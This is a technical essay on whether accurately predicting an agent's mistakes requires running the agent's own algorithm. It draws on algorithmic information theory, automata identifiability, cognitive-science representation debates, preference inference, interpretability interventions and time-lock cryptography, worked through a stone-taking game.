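The claim about short descriptions has a precise version. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some output x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Let E be the table of an agent's move probabilities over some set of situations, and let A be the length of the agent's own program. A short wrapper program can run the agent's program in every situation, follow each possible outcome of its random choices, and print the resulting probabilities. If the wrapper is c bits long, then

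K(E) ≤ A + c.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses the same kind of bound for a controller coupled to the system it controls. The complexity of the pair's output is at most the complexity of the pair plus a constant.

The bound holds for every agent, but it is only an upper limit. It guarantees that some program of at most A + c bits prints the table, because the wrapped agent does. It gives no reason to think that the wrapped agent is the *shortest* such program. Proving that would require showing that every shorter program fails to print the table, which is impossible in general because no algorithm can compute K for every output.

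A further result in Ruffini's paper shows how much turns on the difference. Suppose a reasoner considers all programs and gives a program of length ℓ a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The reasoner then sees the output x and discards every program that does not print it. The weight left on a surviving program p is, up to a constant factor,

2^(K(x) − |p|),

where |p| is the length of p. If the agent's program is 20 bits longer than the shortest program for its mistakes, it has about a millionth of the shortest program's weight. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. So a strong preference for short programs works against the agent's algorithm whenever there is a slightly shorter surrogate, and agents have no particular reason to be short. A person's way of playing chess comes from teachers, habits and a brain that evolved for other purposes,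 and a description of the person's blunders need not include all of that.

The stone game has a shorter surrogate, the remainder rule, which fits on one line of code. The search takes about half a dozen lines because it has to switch between the players, stop after three moves, compare the values and handle ties.

Adding situations does not distinguish the search from the remainder rule. If the piles go up to 1,000, the lookup table needs 1,000 rows and is longer than either, but the search and the rule do not get longer, and they agree at every pile size. Making the agent cleverer doesn't distinguish them either. An agent that looks d moves ahead, where d is odd, plays perfectly up to a pile of 2d + 1 and at random above it. If the agent looks five moves ahead instead of three, the only changes are the rule's cut-off, from 7 to 11, and the search's depth, from 3 to 5.

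Program lengths depend on the programming language, and changing the language can shift them by up to a constant. In a language with a built-in command for searching games, the search might be the shorter program. For something as small as the stone game, the shift can exceed the difference in length between the candidates, so there is no definite shortest description. The constant matters less for a large agent, but the agent's program still isn't necessarily the shortest.

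The claim is more plausible when there is no pattern to exploit. Suppose every game came with its own randomly drawn list of permitted moves for each pile, which both the agent and the predictor could see. There would be too many possible games for a table, and no remainder rule would cover them all. The shortest accurate predictor would probably have to plan by working out the consequences of moves, but it would not have to search forward as the agent does. It could start from the smallest pile, record for each pile who can force a win and in how many moves, and ignore any win more than three moves away. This would give the same probabilities as the three-move search, using a different algorithm of about the same length.

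The condition "over enough situations" can also require a lot of data. With limited data, the best description minimizes the sum of the predictor's length and its log loss on the data. If a quirk of the agent's process takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit per prediction, including it reduces this sum only after 100,000 predictions. A predictor that keeps the sum small will leave out the agent's rarer quirks until the data include a great many of their effects.

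### What training selects

Even if the agent's program were the shortest description, training would have to find it. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost all training methods to favour simple solutions to some degree, and they regard a mesa-optimizer as a compressed policy. They give the example of a long maze, where a list of every turn may be longer than a general program for finding paths. Enough pressure towards short programs could then produce a path-finder even if training included only that maze. They contrast this with tic-tac-toe, where search adds nothing because a few simple rules are enough to play perfectly.

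They also give a toy model of when training favours search. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a system that can do x bits of optimization for itself, each time it runs, costs f(x). The rest of the budget goes into tuning the system and has to be spread over all N situations, so each situation receives

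(P − f(x))/N + x.

In the model from "Risks from Learned Optimization", P is the number of bits training can use to specify a system, and f(x) is the number needed to build in x bits of search. The remaining bits tune the system and are divided among the situations it faces. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x. With 10 situations, each bit of search adds one bit in every situation but takes away two bits of tuning, so the best x is zero. With 100 situations it takes away only 0.2, so the best x is as large as the budget allows. Diversity therefore favours systems that work things out when they run. This applies to search in general, so it would favour the capped expert as much as the agent's own algorithm. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls several of the model's simplifications questionable, and expects a penalty on running time to push the other way, towards precomputed rules of thumb.

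The evidence from real networks is less clear. Levine points out that large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when researchers replace the correct labels with random ones, so a network's size alone does not force it to find a short description. Many parameter settings fit the same data but give different outputs on other inputs. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step, ends at one of these settings.

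Levine describes one theory of which solution a learner settles on, called singular learning theory. It covers an idealised learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, for which a solution is simple if a large share of the possible settings come close to it. Suppose two models each have two parameters, a and b, between −1 and 1. If the first model's loss is a² + b², only a tiny disc of settings, about 0.008% of them, has a loss below 0.0001. If the second model's loss is a²b², the settings with a loss that low are those close to either axis, about 5.6% of them. When two solutions fit equally well, the idealised learner gives more weight to the simpler one as the data grow.

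This is a different notion of simplicity from program length, and the numbered argument works only if they are the same. A short search procedure might require a more exact arrangement of weights than a long collection of rules of thumb, which might be easy to implement in thousands of slightly different ways. Levine calls it "a central open question" whether gradient descent shares even the idealised learner's preference.

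Studies of small networks show that training need not recover the process that produced the data. Levine describes a network that learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The training examples can be produced by adding and dividing, but the network learned to represent numbers as waves, in effect as turns of a clock hand, and combined the turns to get the answer. In related tasks, networks use different parts of the mathematics depending on the random starting point of their training. These networks predicted correct answers, and an agent's mistakes might constrain a network more tightly. But they learned from noiseless examples of a very short program, which should have made the program easier to recover.

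### Whether agent-like behaviour needs an agent-like architecture

The researcher Scott Garrabrant had already asked a more general version of the question in August 2019, according to LessWrong's index page *Agent-Structure Problem*. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an output that should lead to the goal according to the model. Garrabrant did not think the question was well specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the answer was yes without being trivial.

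A giant lookup table that behaves like an agent but searches for nothing is the obvious counterexample. Garrabrant replied that something had to produce the table, and perhaps the only way to find one with agent-like behaviour among all the possible tables is to use an agent-like process. The same applies to a program that prints every possible table, because someone would still have to pick out the right one. The longer form of the conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever brought it to the observer's attention. A commenter brought up the *Sphex* wasp, which always gives the same response to the same stimulus. Its behaviour looks purposeful, and on this view the search took place in the wasp's evolution.

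The reply is plausible, but it does little to support the numbered argument. Somebody could fill in the stone game's lookup table by running the agent's search for every pile, or by watching the agent play thousands of games and counting its moves. Either way, the search took place, but the table doesn't contain it. A predictor trained on an agent's behaviour always has the agent in its causal history, so Garrabrant's conjecture could be true of every such predictor even if none of them contained any search.

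Later researchers have tried to make the conjecture precise enough to prove. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposed running a class of policies in a class of environments and keeping the policies that perform well. Lookup tables would pass this test, so Altair added a cap on the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, which means over a million rows after 20 steps with two possible observations per step. Altair hoped for a theorem giving the least agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, running time and performance, but wrote that the team did not yet have a conjecture in the mathematical sense.

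A cap on a policy's length rules out lookup tables but not rules of thumb. Altair's example is a maze without loops, where a policy that always follows the left-hand wall reaches the exit without planning. The proposed remedy is to use a more varied class of environments. The remainder rule is the same sort of policy as wall-following, and because it is shorter than the search, any length cap that allows the search also allows the rule.

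Other work has produced theorems, by asking for less. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals made of several steps. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent's choices can recover the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to another. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals, such as getting some result at most k times or more than k times, and to note where its choice switches. If the agent's success rate is within a fraction δ of the best possible for all goals of up to n steps, the estimate of a transition with probability P is off by at most

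√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a transition has probability 1/2 and the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the recovered probability is off by at most 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that no such recovery is possible for agents that optimize only for the next step.

The theorem is about the environment an agent has mastered, whereas a predictor of mistakes would need the agent's method of choosing. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works, so it applies to an enormous table of correct choices as well as to a planner. Levine makes the related point that such results leave open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

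Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives results that bear more directly on an agent's internal states. The proofs treat an agent's choices as bets. If one of two bets succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that picks the worse one 10% of the time falls 7.5% short of the best possible success rate. An agent whose average shortfall is small must therefore usually pick the better bet, and if two histories call for opposite bets, it must be in different internal states after them. Nayebi also proves that, under certain minimality assumptions, any two agents whose shortfall approaches zero draw the same decision-relevant distinctions, though they may encode them differently. The proofs don't require an agent to draw distinctions that its tasks never test.

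A similar conclusion holds for predictors of mistakes, and it can be reached without Nayebi's methods. To reach the lowest possible log loss on the stone-game agent, a predictor must give different predictions for any two piles where the agent's move probabilities differ. It therefore has to separate four groups of piles: 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and all the others. The remainder rule and the lookup table both do this without looking ahead.

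## What behaviour can reveal about the process behind it

A predictor is trained only on a record of what the agent did, and that record provides no evidence for one process over another if both give the same probabilities in every recorded situation. Predicting mistakes can therefore force a predictor to run the agent's algorithm only if that algorithm is *identifiable*, meaning that no system without it would produce the same data. Results from automata theory, psychology, economics and neural network research show which features of a process are identifiable, and from what data.

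### Machines that no experiment can separate

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) studies a very general form of the problem. Its machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to its next state, and each state has a fixed output. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs, but cannot open the machine.

Suppose a machine accepts stones one at a time and lights a lamp whenever it holds a multiple of four, which in the stone game is a losing position for the player to move. It needs only four states, arranged in a ring, with the lamp on in one of them. A machine with eight states in a ring and the lamp on in two opposite states behaves identically for every sequence of stones. Any finite machine has a larger equivalent like this, because a state can always be duplicated and some of the transitions into it redirected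 to the copy. Behaviour can therefore show that a machine has at least four states, but not that it has exactly four.

Real experiments also end, which leaves more room for doubt. Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, other machines would have given the same results but would differ from it in some further experiment. For example, a machine could behave like the four-state ring for a thousand stones and then leave its lamp off for good. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. It seems to repeat its input, but for 6 it returns 126. Its rule is (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the product is zero for the first five inputs.

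Moore also proved that some machines have states that all differ in their behaviour, yet no experiment on a single copy is sure to reveal which state it began in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* likens this theorem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. An example is a machine with two buttons, four states, A to D, and a lamp that is on only in D. The first button moves A to D, B to A, C to D and D to B. The second moves A to C, B to C, C to D and D to B. The lamp distinguishes D from the other states, and for any two of the others, some button press tells them apart. But if the lamp is off and the experimenter presses the first button, A and C both end up in D, and nothing that happens later can show which it was. If the experimenter presses the second button instead, the same happens to A and B, which both end up in C.

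This loss does not matter to a predictor, which needs the agent's current state to predict its next action. Moore also proved that, if all the states of a machine differ in behaviour, some experiment determines which state the machine is in when the experiment ends.

### Different representations with compensating processes

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural evidence could not decide between the two. A theory of what people store makes no predictions without an account of the processes that operate on the stored material, and a change in those processes can compensate for a change in the representation, leaving the predictions the same.

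Suppose a theory says that a person encodes a stimulus s as a representation E(s), transforms it by a process T, and produces a response by a process O, so the response is O(T(E(s))). Take any one-to-one translation f into another kind of representation, with inverse f⁻¹. A rival theory can encode the stimulus as f(E(s)), transform it by applying f⁻¹, then T, then f, and produce the response by applying f⁻¹, then O. The translations cancel, so the two theories always predict the same response.

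In the stone game, one player might think of the pile as a number and another as a row of tally marks. To take two stones, the first subtracts two and the second rubs out two marks, but they will always make the same moves.

Anderson also built a deliberately crude picture theory to show how hard such theories are to refute. It stored a chess position as several overlapping grids of coloured dots, with links between them and verbal labels such as "knight attacks king". Part of the board was missing and the black king was in the wrong place. Critics had objected that people can call up an image from a description such as "my living room", which would be impossible if pictures were stored without descriptions. Anderson's labels answered this objection. He concluded that simplicity and efficiency might help settle some questions, such as whether people have one code or two, but that only decisive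 physiological data could show whether a representation is pictorial.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support these conclusions. One mistake Hayes-Roth lists is assuming that a reversible translation always connects the states of rival theories. In the stone game, for example, suppose a player remembers only the remainder when the pile is divided by four. Piles of 5 and 9 both leave a remainder of one, so no translation can recover the pile size, and no compensating process can make this player play differently at 5 and 9. The three-move agent does play differently there, so a few games are enough to rule out this representation. Anderson's argument holds for representations that carry the same information, but behaviour can rule out those that lose something the agent's choices depend on.

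Pylyshyn agreed with Anderson that representation and process have to be judged as a pair, but was more hopeful about telling pairs apart. According to Buller, Pylyshyn relied mainly on *relative complexity evidence*, which is evidence, such as response times, of how much work different inputs take. A mimic that translates back and forth does extra work, which might affect its response times.

Buller objects that timing is evidence about the algorithm only if steps of the same kind correspond to brain processes of the same kind. The stone-game agent has more lines of play to follow at a pile of 9 than at a pile of 2. It should take longer at 9 if it follows them one after another, but not necessarily if its hardware follows them all at once, even though the search is the same. Buller concludes that research into mental procedures has to go hand in hand with research into the brain. An observer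 also can't just pick the most efficient theory that fits, because, as Buller points out, the whole-list checking in Sternberg's experiment suggests that the brain does not always use the most efficient method.

### When behaviour carries no evidence at all

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turned the problem into one of counting evidence. For any claim about a system's mechanism, they look for the closest system that would make the claim false, and ask how much evidence one trial gives, on average, for the real system over that rival. Call this amount D, measured in natural-log units. Anyone who wants to assert the claim, and to be wrong at most a fraction α of the time, needs on average at least

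ln(1/α) / D

trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

They then built two small networks for which D is exactly zero. The first is *recurrent*, meaning that its units feed back into each other. Each of its four units takes input from the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on, but the units are noisy and respond correctly 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second is a *feed-forward* chain, in which signals travel only one way. Each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets the first unit of each network and reads an output two time steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network and the third unit of the chain.

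In both networks the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever states the other units start in. If a unit's two states are written as +1 and −1, computing odd or even amounts to multiplying. After two steps in the recurrent network, the product includes the first unit's starting value, which is the input, three times and every other starting value twice. Each pair of equal values multiplies to 1, which leaves the input times some noise. The noise averages 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, or about 0.155. The chain copies the input twice, and He and colleagues chose its reliability so that the combined noise from the two copies also averages 0.155.

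Recording one unit between input and output distinguishes the networks. If the sensor gives false readings 10% of the time, recording one such unit gives expected odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches those odds in about four trials.

Some behavioural trials would also distinguish the networks, because their outputs match only at a delay of two steps and differ at one or three. But He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this kind can be matched by a feed-forward network at any delay chosen in advance. The feed-forward network has one copy of all the units for the starting state and one for each time step, and each copy feeds the next. A network of four units that runs for five steps therefore becomes one of 24 units.

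This twin is a weaker example of a surrogate than the short chain, because it computes the same intermediate values as the original, in the same order, and differs only in having separate parts for each step. It would therefore pass the test for containing the original's algorithm at the level of steps. The chain would fail that test because it never computes whether an odd number of units are on.

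### One pattern of choices, three explanations

Suppose an agent has three possible moves, worth 2, 1 and 0 to it, and it takes them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time. These numbers follow the *softmax* rule, which gives move i the probability

e^(vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the value of move i. Here the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and 7.39/11.11 is 0.665.

At least three different processes produce exactly these choices. In one, the agent sees each move's value with a random error added and takes the move that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, the result is softmax. This is equivalent to a race between three alarm clocks that ring at random, on average 7.39, 2.72 and 1 times an hour. The fastest clock rings first with probability 0.665, its share of the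 total rate.

In another, the agent sees the values perfectly but likes to be unpredictable. It chooses its probabilities to maximise its average value plus the entropy of its choice, measured in natural-log units. Always taking the best move scores 2 + 0 = 2, and choosing evenly scores 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The softmax probabilities score 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41. No others do as well, because the score equals 2.41 minus the KL divergence of the chosen probabilities from the softmax ones.

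The third process is rational inattention. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay consider an agent that doesn't know the values of its moves in advance and can learn about them, but loses utility in proportion to how much its uncertainty falls. They prove that the optimal agent chooses by a version of softmax in which each move also has a weight for how attractive it looked beforehand. If the moves looked alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the rule is plain softmax.

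A predictor that reproduces these probabilities has the lowest possible log loss for all three agents, but whether a choice is a mistake depends on the process that produced it. The agent that misjudges values makes a mistake 33.5% of the time. The agent that likes to be unpredictable makes none, because variety is part of its goal. The inattentive agent often takes a worse move, but the effort of being more careful would have outweighed the benefit.

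New situations can separate the three agents. Suppose an exact duplicate of the best move becomes available, and the agent knows it is a duplicate. The agent that misjudges values now has two chances to overrate a good move, and takes one or the other 80% of the time. The inattentive agent has nothing new to learn, so it still takes one of them only 66.5% of the time. The agent that likes to be unpredictable also rises to 80% if it counts the duplicates as different moves, so telling it apart from the first agent requires another test, such as offering to remove every move except the best. An agent that knows it misjudges values should accept, since it would get 2 instead of an average of 1.58. The agent that likes to be unpredictable should refuse, since it would get 2 instead of 2.41.

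### Goals and mistakes cannot be separated by behaviour alone

The three softmax agents share the same values for the moves. If an observer doesn't know the agent's values either, far more explanations fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe an agent as a goal plus a *planner*, which is any rule that turns goals into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour.

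Several pairs fit the stone-game agent's table perfectly:

- The agent wants to win and looks three moves ahead.
- The agent wants to lose, looks three moves ahead, and always picks the move that seems worst for its goal.
- The agent wants to make the moves that the table lists, is a flawless planner, and breaks ties at random.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the goal.

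In the third case the agent makes no mistakes at any pile. Likewise, a father who loses to his daughter on purpose may leave the same record of games as a father who can't play.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out silly ones. Any pair of goal and planner that fits the agent's behaviour can generate it, so a description of the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But "wants to do exactly this, and is a flawless planner" is longer than that shortest description only by a small constant, so silly explanations like this are always among the simplest. They argue that the explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it also has to distinguish the goal from the mistakes.

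An observer therefore needs an outside assumption, such as that the agent wants to win. People make such assumptions all the time, and the observers in the maze experiment by Alanqary and colleagues seem to have done so easily. A predictor scored by log loss doesn't need one, because log loss doesn't depend on whether an action was a mistake. This weakens the numbered argument for a reason unrelated to search. If the data don't determine which of the agent's actions are mistakes, they can't force the predictor to represent them as mistakes.

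### What behaviour does determine

Two machines that behave identically must still have something in common. The eight-state ring and the four-state ring both separate piles by their remainder after division by four. Moore proved that, for machines that can get from any state to any other, the smallest machine that behaves like a given one is unique except for the names of its states. To find it, one sorts the states into groups with the same output, then splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same input, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the eight-state ring, opposite states stay in the same group, so the four pairs become the states of the four-state ring.

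Behaviour determines the distinctions that any machine with that behaviour must make. The real machine may make more, and its behaviour doesn't show which ones.

A similar theorem covers random processes. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) groups together all histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next, and calls these groups *causal states*. To predict as well as possible, a predictor must be in different internal states after histories from different groups, but it never needs to distinguish histories within a group. So the causal states are the smallest set of states that allows the best possible prediction, and that set is unique.

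These groups can differ from the agent's own states. The stone-game agent is in different states at piles of 4 and 8, but both piles belong to the same group if the task is to predict its next move.

A predictor can need more states than the agent has. Suppose the agent has two moods. When careful, it always finds the winning move at piles of 9, 10 and 11, and when careless it guesses. After each such move it changes mood with probability 1/10. The predictor can't see the agent's mood, so it tracks the probability that the agent is careless, rather than the mood itself. If this probability starts at 0.50, it falls to 0.30 after one correct move, then to 0.20, 0.16 and 0.15. Further correct moves bring it closer to 0.14 without reaching it, and a wrong move raises it to 0.90. Each value gives a different prediction, so the best predictor of this two-state agent needs infinitely many states.

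The strongest positive result concerns neural networks. In a *ReLU* network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called its bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two kinds of change to the weights never affect the network's output: swapping two units in the same layer, and rescaling a unit by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, for every design whose input and hidden layers all have at least two units, there is a region of weight settings where no other changes leave the output the same. In that region, someone who knew the network's design and its output for every possible input could work out every weight, up to swapping and rescaling.

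This theorem seems to give the numbered argument the step it needs from behaviour to mechanism, but its conditions are strict. "Most" in the title refers to designs, not weights. For each of these designs, the theorem guarantees only a region of weights of positive size, which may be a small part of the whole. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks from which no unit can be removed, but whose weights can still change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without affecting the output. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the design. It can show that two networks of the same design with the same outputs have the same weights, but it doesn't apply to an agent and a predictor of different designs, such as a human brain and a language model. Finally, the observer needs the exact output for every possible input, which training data never supply.

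### New situations and changed rules

More data of the right kind can still rule out many candidates. In the stone game, suppose an observer is sure that the agent searches but doesn't know how far ahead it looks. Agents that look three, four and five moves ahead all play alike at piles of 1 to 8, and at 12. They differ only in between:

| Pile | Chance of the winning move, three moves ahead | Four moves ahead | Five moves ahead |
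|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The agent that looks four moves ahead can't see the win at 9, but it sees that the other two moves lose, so it picks the remaining one.

A million games that never reach a pile of 9, 10 or 11 reveal nothing about whether the agent looks three or five moves ahead. At those piles, each winning move triples the odds in favour of five, because an agent that looks five moves ahead always makes it and one that looks three ahead makes it with probability 1/3. Three winning moves in a row turn even odds into 27 to 1. A single losing move rules out five, and an agent that looks three moves ahead will make one after 1.5 tries on average. The formula from He and colleagues gives the same answer. Each winning move adds ln 3, or 1.10, of evidence, and being wrong at most 5% of the time requires ln 20, or 3.00, so the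 observer needs at least 2.7 moves on average.

Log loss therefore pushes a predictor towards the right search depth. A predictor that assumed three moves for an agent that looks five ahead would have a log loss 1.58 bits higher at each of the three piles. But a depth of three is correct only if the agent searches. The remainder rule doesn't look ahead, yet its play would lead the same observer to the same conclusion. Estimates of how far ahead human players look also assume that the players search.

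To find out whether the agent searches, the observer can change the rules. If players may now take up to four stones, perfect play is to leave a multiple of five. The three-move search needs no changes because it works from the new list of moves. At a pile of 6, for example, it finds that taking one leaves five, so the opponent can't finish the pile and must leave four or fewer, which the agent can then take. The search now plays perfectly up to a pile of 9.

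Its copies do less well in the new game. The one-move search still counts 0 and 4 as good piles to leave. The lookup table still plays the moves stored for the old game. The capped expert works out the correct move but still discards it when the pile is above 7.

| Pile | Winning move | Chance of a mistake: three-move search | Capped expert | One-move search | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
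| 4 | take 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | take 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | take 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | take 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 9 | take 4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

One move at a pile of 6 is enough to tell the search from the one-move search, which takes two stones, leaves four and loses at once. Ruling out the capped expert takes longer, because each winning move at a pile of 8 or 9 multiplies the odds favouring the search over the capped expert by only 4.

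But ruling out these copies doesn't establish that the agent searches. If players may take up to m stones, the three-move agent plays perfectly up to a pile of 2m + 1 and at random above it. A more general remainder rule, which divides by m + 1 and guesses above 2m + 1, therefore matches it for every m. Testing the agent with arbitrary lists of permitted moves for each pile would rule out that rule too. It wouldn't rule out the procedure that works upward from the smallest pile, because that procedure plays exactly like the search under any rules.

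Changing the rules can thus show that an agent works out the consequences of moves, and roughly how far ahead, but not in what order. The same test works on a predictor. If it has learned only from games with the old rules and still predicts the agent's play under the new ones, it must have something more general than a table or the "leave 4" rule. If it fails, it may still have predicted the agent perfectly in the original game.

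### Looking inside

Only the intermediate steps distinguish the forward search from the upward procedure. He et al. examined the intermediate steps of 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, which they had trained to read a string of ones and zeros and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find out which units carried the answer, the researchers gave a network two different beginnings of a string, copied the values of some units from one run into the other, and let the network finish reading. If its final answer matched the beginning the copied values came from, those units carried the odd-or-even information. He and colleagues define the *circuit* as the smallest group of units that passes this test more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

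Language models gave similar results. Two models from the same family, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, need exactly three *attention heads* to recall a country's capital. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. A third model, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs exactly two. All three models answer correctly at least 99.9% of the time. In six GPT-2-type models, the circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence had three heads in one model and two in the other five.

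These are good examples of equal accuracy with different internals, but they are weaker evidence of different algorithms. In all 30 small networks, copying a few values carried over whether the count was odd or even. At that level of detail, they all run the same algorithm, tracking whether the count is odd or even, but store the result in different numbers of units. The networks were also matched on accuracy and not on their exact probabilities, so a closer comparison of outputs might have distinguished some of them.

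Recording a system's internal parts can also leave some of its properties undetermined, so an experimenter may have to intervene on the system as well. In one of the four-unit networks, if one unit is unrecorded, no number of recordings of the next time step can show how reliable that unit is. If two units are hidden, recordings of any length reveal only the product of their reliabilities. Setting one of the hidden units by hand, once per trial, removes the ambiguity.

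When researchers can intervene, the number of interventions needed is manageable. He et al. registered 223 claims about circuits in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, along with a prediction of how many interventions each would take. They confirmed 220 of them, and 89% took about as many interventions as predicted. Showing that a small group of heads is enough takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller group is. For one model, 100 interventions showed that three heads were enough to recall capitals, but ruling out every pair took about 114,000.

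In the stone game, different kinds of data separate different candidates. The table assumes the observer has already seen plenty of play at piles of 1 to 8.

| Candidates | More play at 1 to 8 | Play at 9 to 11 | Four stones allowed | Recordings and interventions inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching three or five moves ahead | no | yes | yes, at piles of 11 to 14 | yes |
| Three-move search or "leave 4" rule | no | no | yes | yes |
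| Three-move search or upward procedure limited to wins within three moves | no | no | no | yes |
| Wants to win or wants to follow the table | no | no | only if the goal stays the same | only with an assumption about what counts as a goal |

The last column is available for trained networks but mostly not for people. Researchers can inspect and intervene on any part of a predictor, but they learn how a chess player thinks largely from moves, timings and reports. To show that a predictor runs a person's algorithm, they would need to know that algorithm in enough detail to compare the two, but behaviour alone would leave several possible algorithms.

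## How much of the agent's computation a predictor can skip

Two claims about predicting an agent's mistakes are easy to confuse when the mistakes come from a long calculation. The *computation claim* is that an accurate predictor must do at least about as much computation as the agent. The *method claim* is that the predictor must carry out the agent's own steps.

The method claim roughly implies the cost claim, since a predictor that carries out the agent's steps does the computation those steps require. The cost claim does not imply the method claim, because several different methods can meet the same minimum amount of computation. At a pile of 9, the three-move search examines 39 moves (3 of its own, 9 replies and 27 further moves), while the capped expert, which labels piles from the smallest upward, examines 24. Even if every accurate predictor had to examine at least 20 moves (the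 remainder rule shows that this is false), both procedures would meet that minimum, though they work in opposite directions.

### Mistakes that take a long calculation

Suppose that before each move an agent computes

2^(2^T) mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N, and N is the product of two prime numbers. Both T and N are part of the situation, so the predictor has them too. If the last binary digit of the result is 1, which means the result is odd, the agent blunders. Otherwise it plays the best move.

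The agent starts with 2 and squares T times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N each time. With N = 77 and T = 10, it gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. This is even, so the agent plays well. With T = 11, the result is 25, which is odd, so it blunders.

Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip most of this. Powers of 2 have the same remainder on division by 77 whenever their exponents differ by a multiple of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The exponent here is 2^10 = 1024, and 1024 mod 60 is 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. The shortcut skips far more work when the numbers are larger. If N has 2,048 binary digits and T is a trillion, the agent does a trillion squarings in a row. Someone who knows the factors needs about 40 squarings to reduce the exponent and at most about 2,048 more to finish.

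A predictor given the factors would predict every mistake with zero log loss. It would still fail the test for containing the agent's algorithm, because no part of it would contain, for example, the agent's billionth intermediate result.

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) uses this calculation to lock a message for a chosen length of time. The scheme assumes that nobody without the factors has a shortcut. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner could prove only part of this, that finding the number that plays the role of 60 is as hard as factoring N. They wrote that repeated squaring "seems to be" intrinsically sequential, and that they knew of no obvious way to share it among many computers. Cryptographers have since proved, for a restricted class of algorithms, that any speed-up is as hard as factoring. Rivest's *Comments and observations about timelocks and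 verifiable delay functions* describes a puzzle of this kind from the 1990s that was solved only decades later.

The assumption fails for N = 77, which is easy to factor. The results also repeat every four squarings, so an observer would soon notice that the agent alternates between two good moves and two blunders. Rivest and colleagues note that a careful choice of numbers guarantees a long cycle, and that a random choice should almost always produce one.

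If the assumption holds, the cost claim is true of any exact predictor that lacks the factors. The method claim is also most plausible here, because repeating the agent's squarings is the only known way to get the answer without the factors. But both claims fail for a predictor that has the factors, so neither follows from the agent's behaviour alone.

### Predicting an optimizer for less than its own cost

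AI safety researchers in an online discussion argued over a more general version of the cost claim. One said it is almost a tautology that nobody can predict an agent accurately without running it, because any algorithm that predicts the agent accurately counts as an instance of the agent. Counting algorithms this way makes the method claim true by definition, but even the stone game's lookup table would then count as the agent.

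Another participant replied that people can often work out what a program will do without running it. They gave the example of a program that computes each Fibonacci number by calling itself for the two before it. The program makes about 2.7 million calls to find the 30th number, but anyone who understands it can get that number with 29 additions.

The first participant then argued more carefully that an optimizer turns computing resources into good results, so a prediction close enough to its output to be equally good must involve as much optimization. The predictor could run a similar algorithm with similar resources, a worse algorithm with more resources, or a better algorithm with fewer. This version of the argument no longer implies that the predictor must run the agent's own algorithm, and it implies that the predictor needs at least as many resources as the agent only if it has no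 better algorithm.

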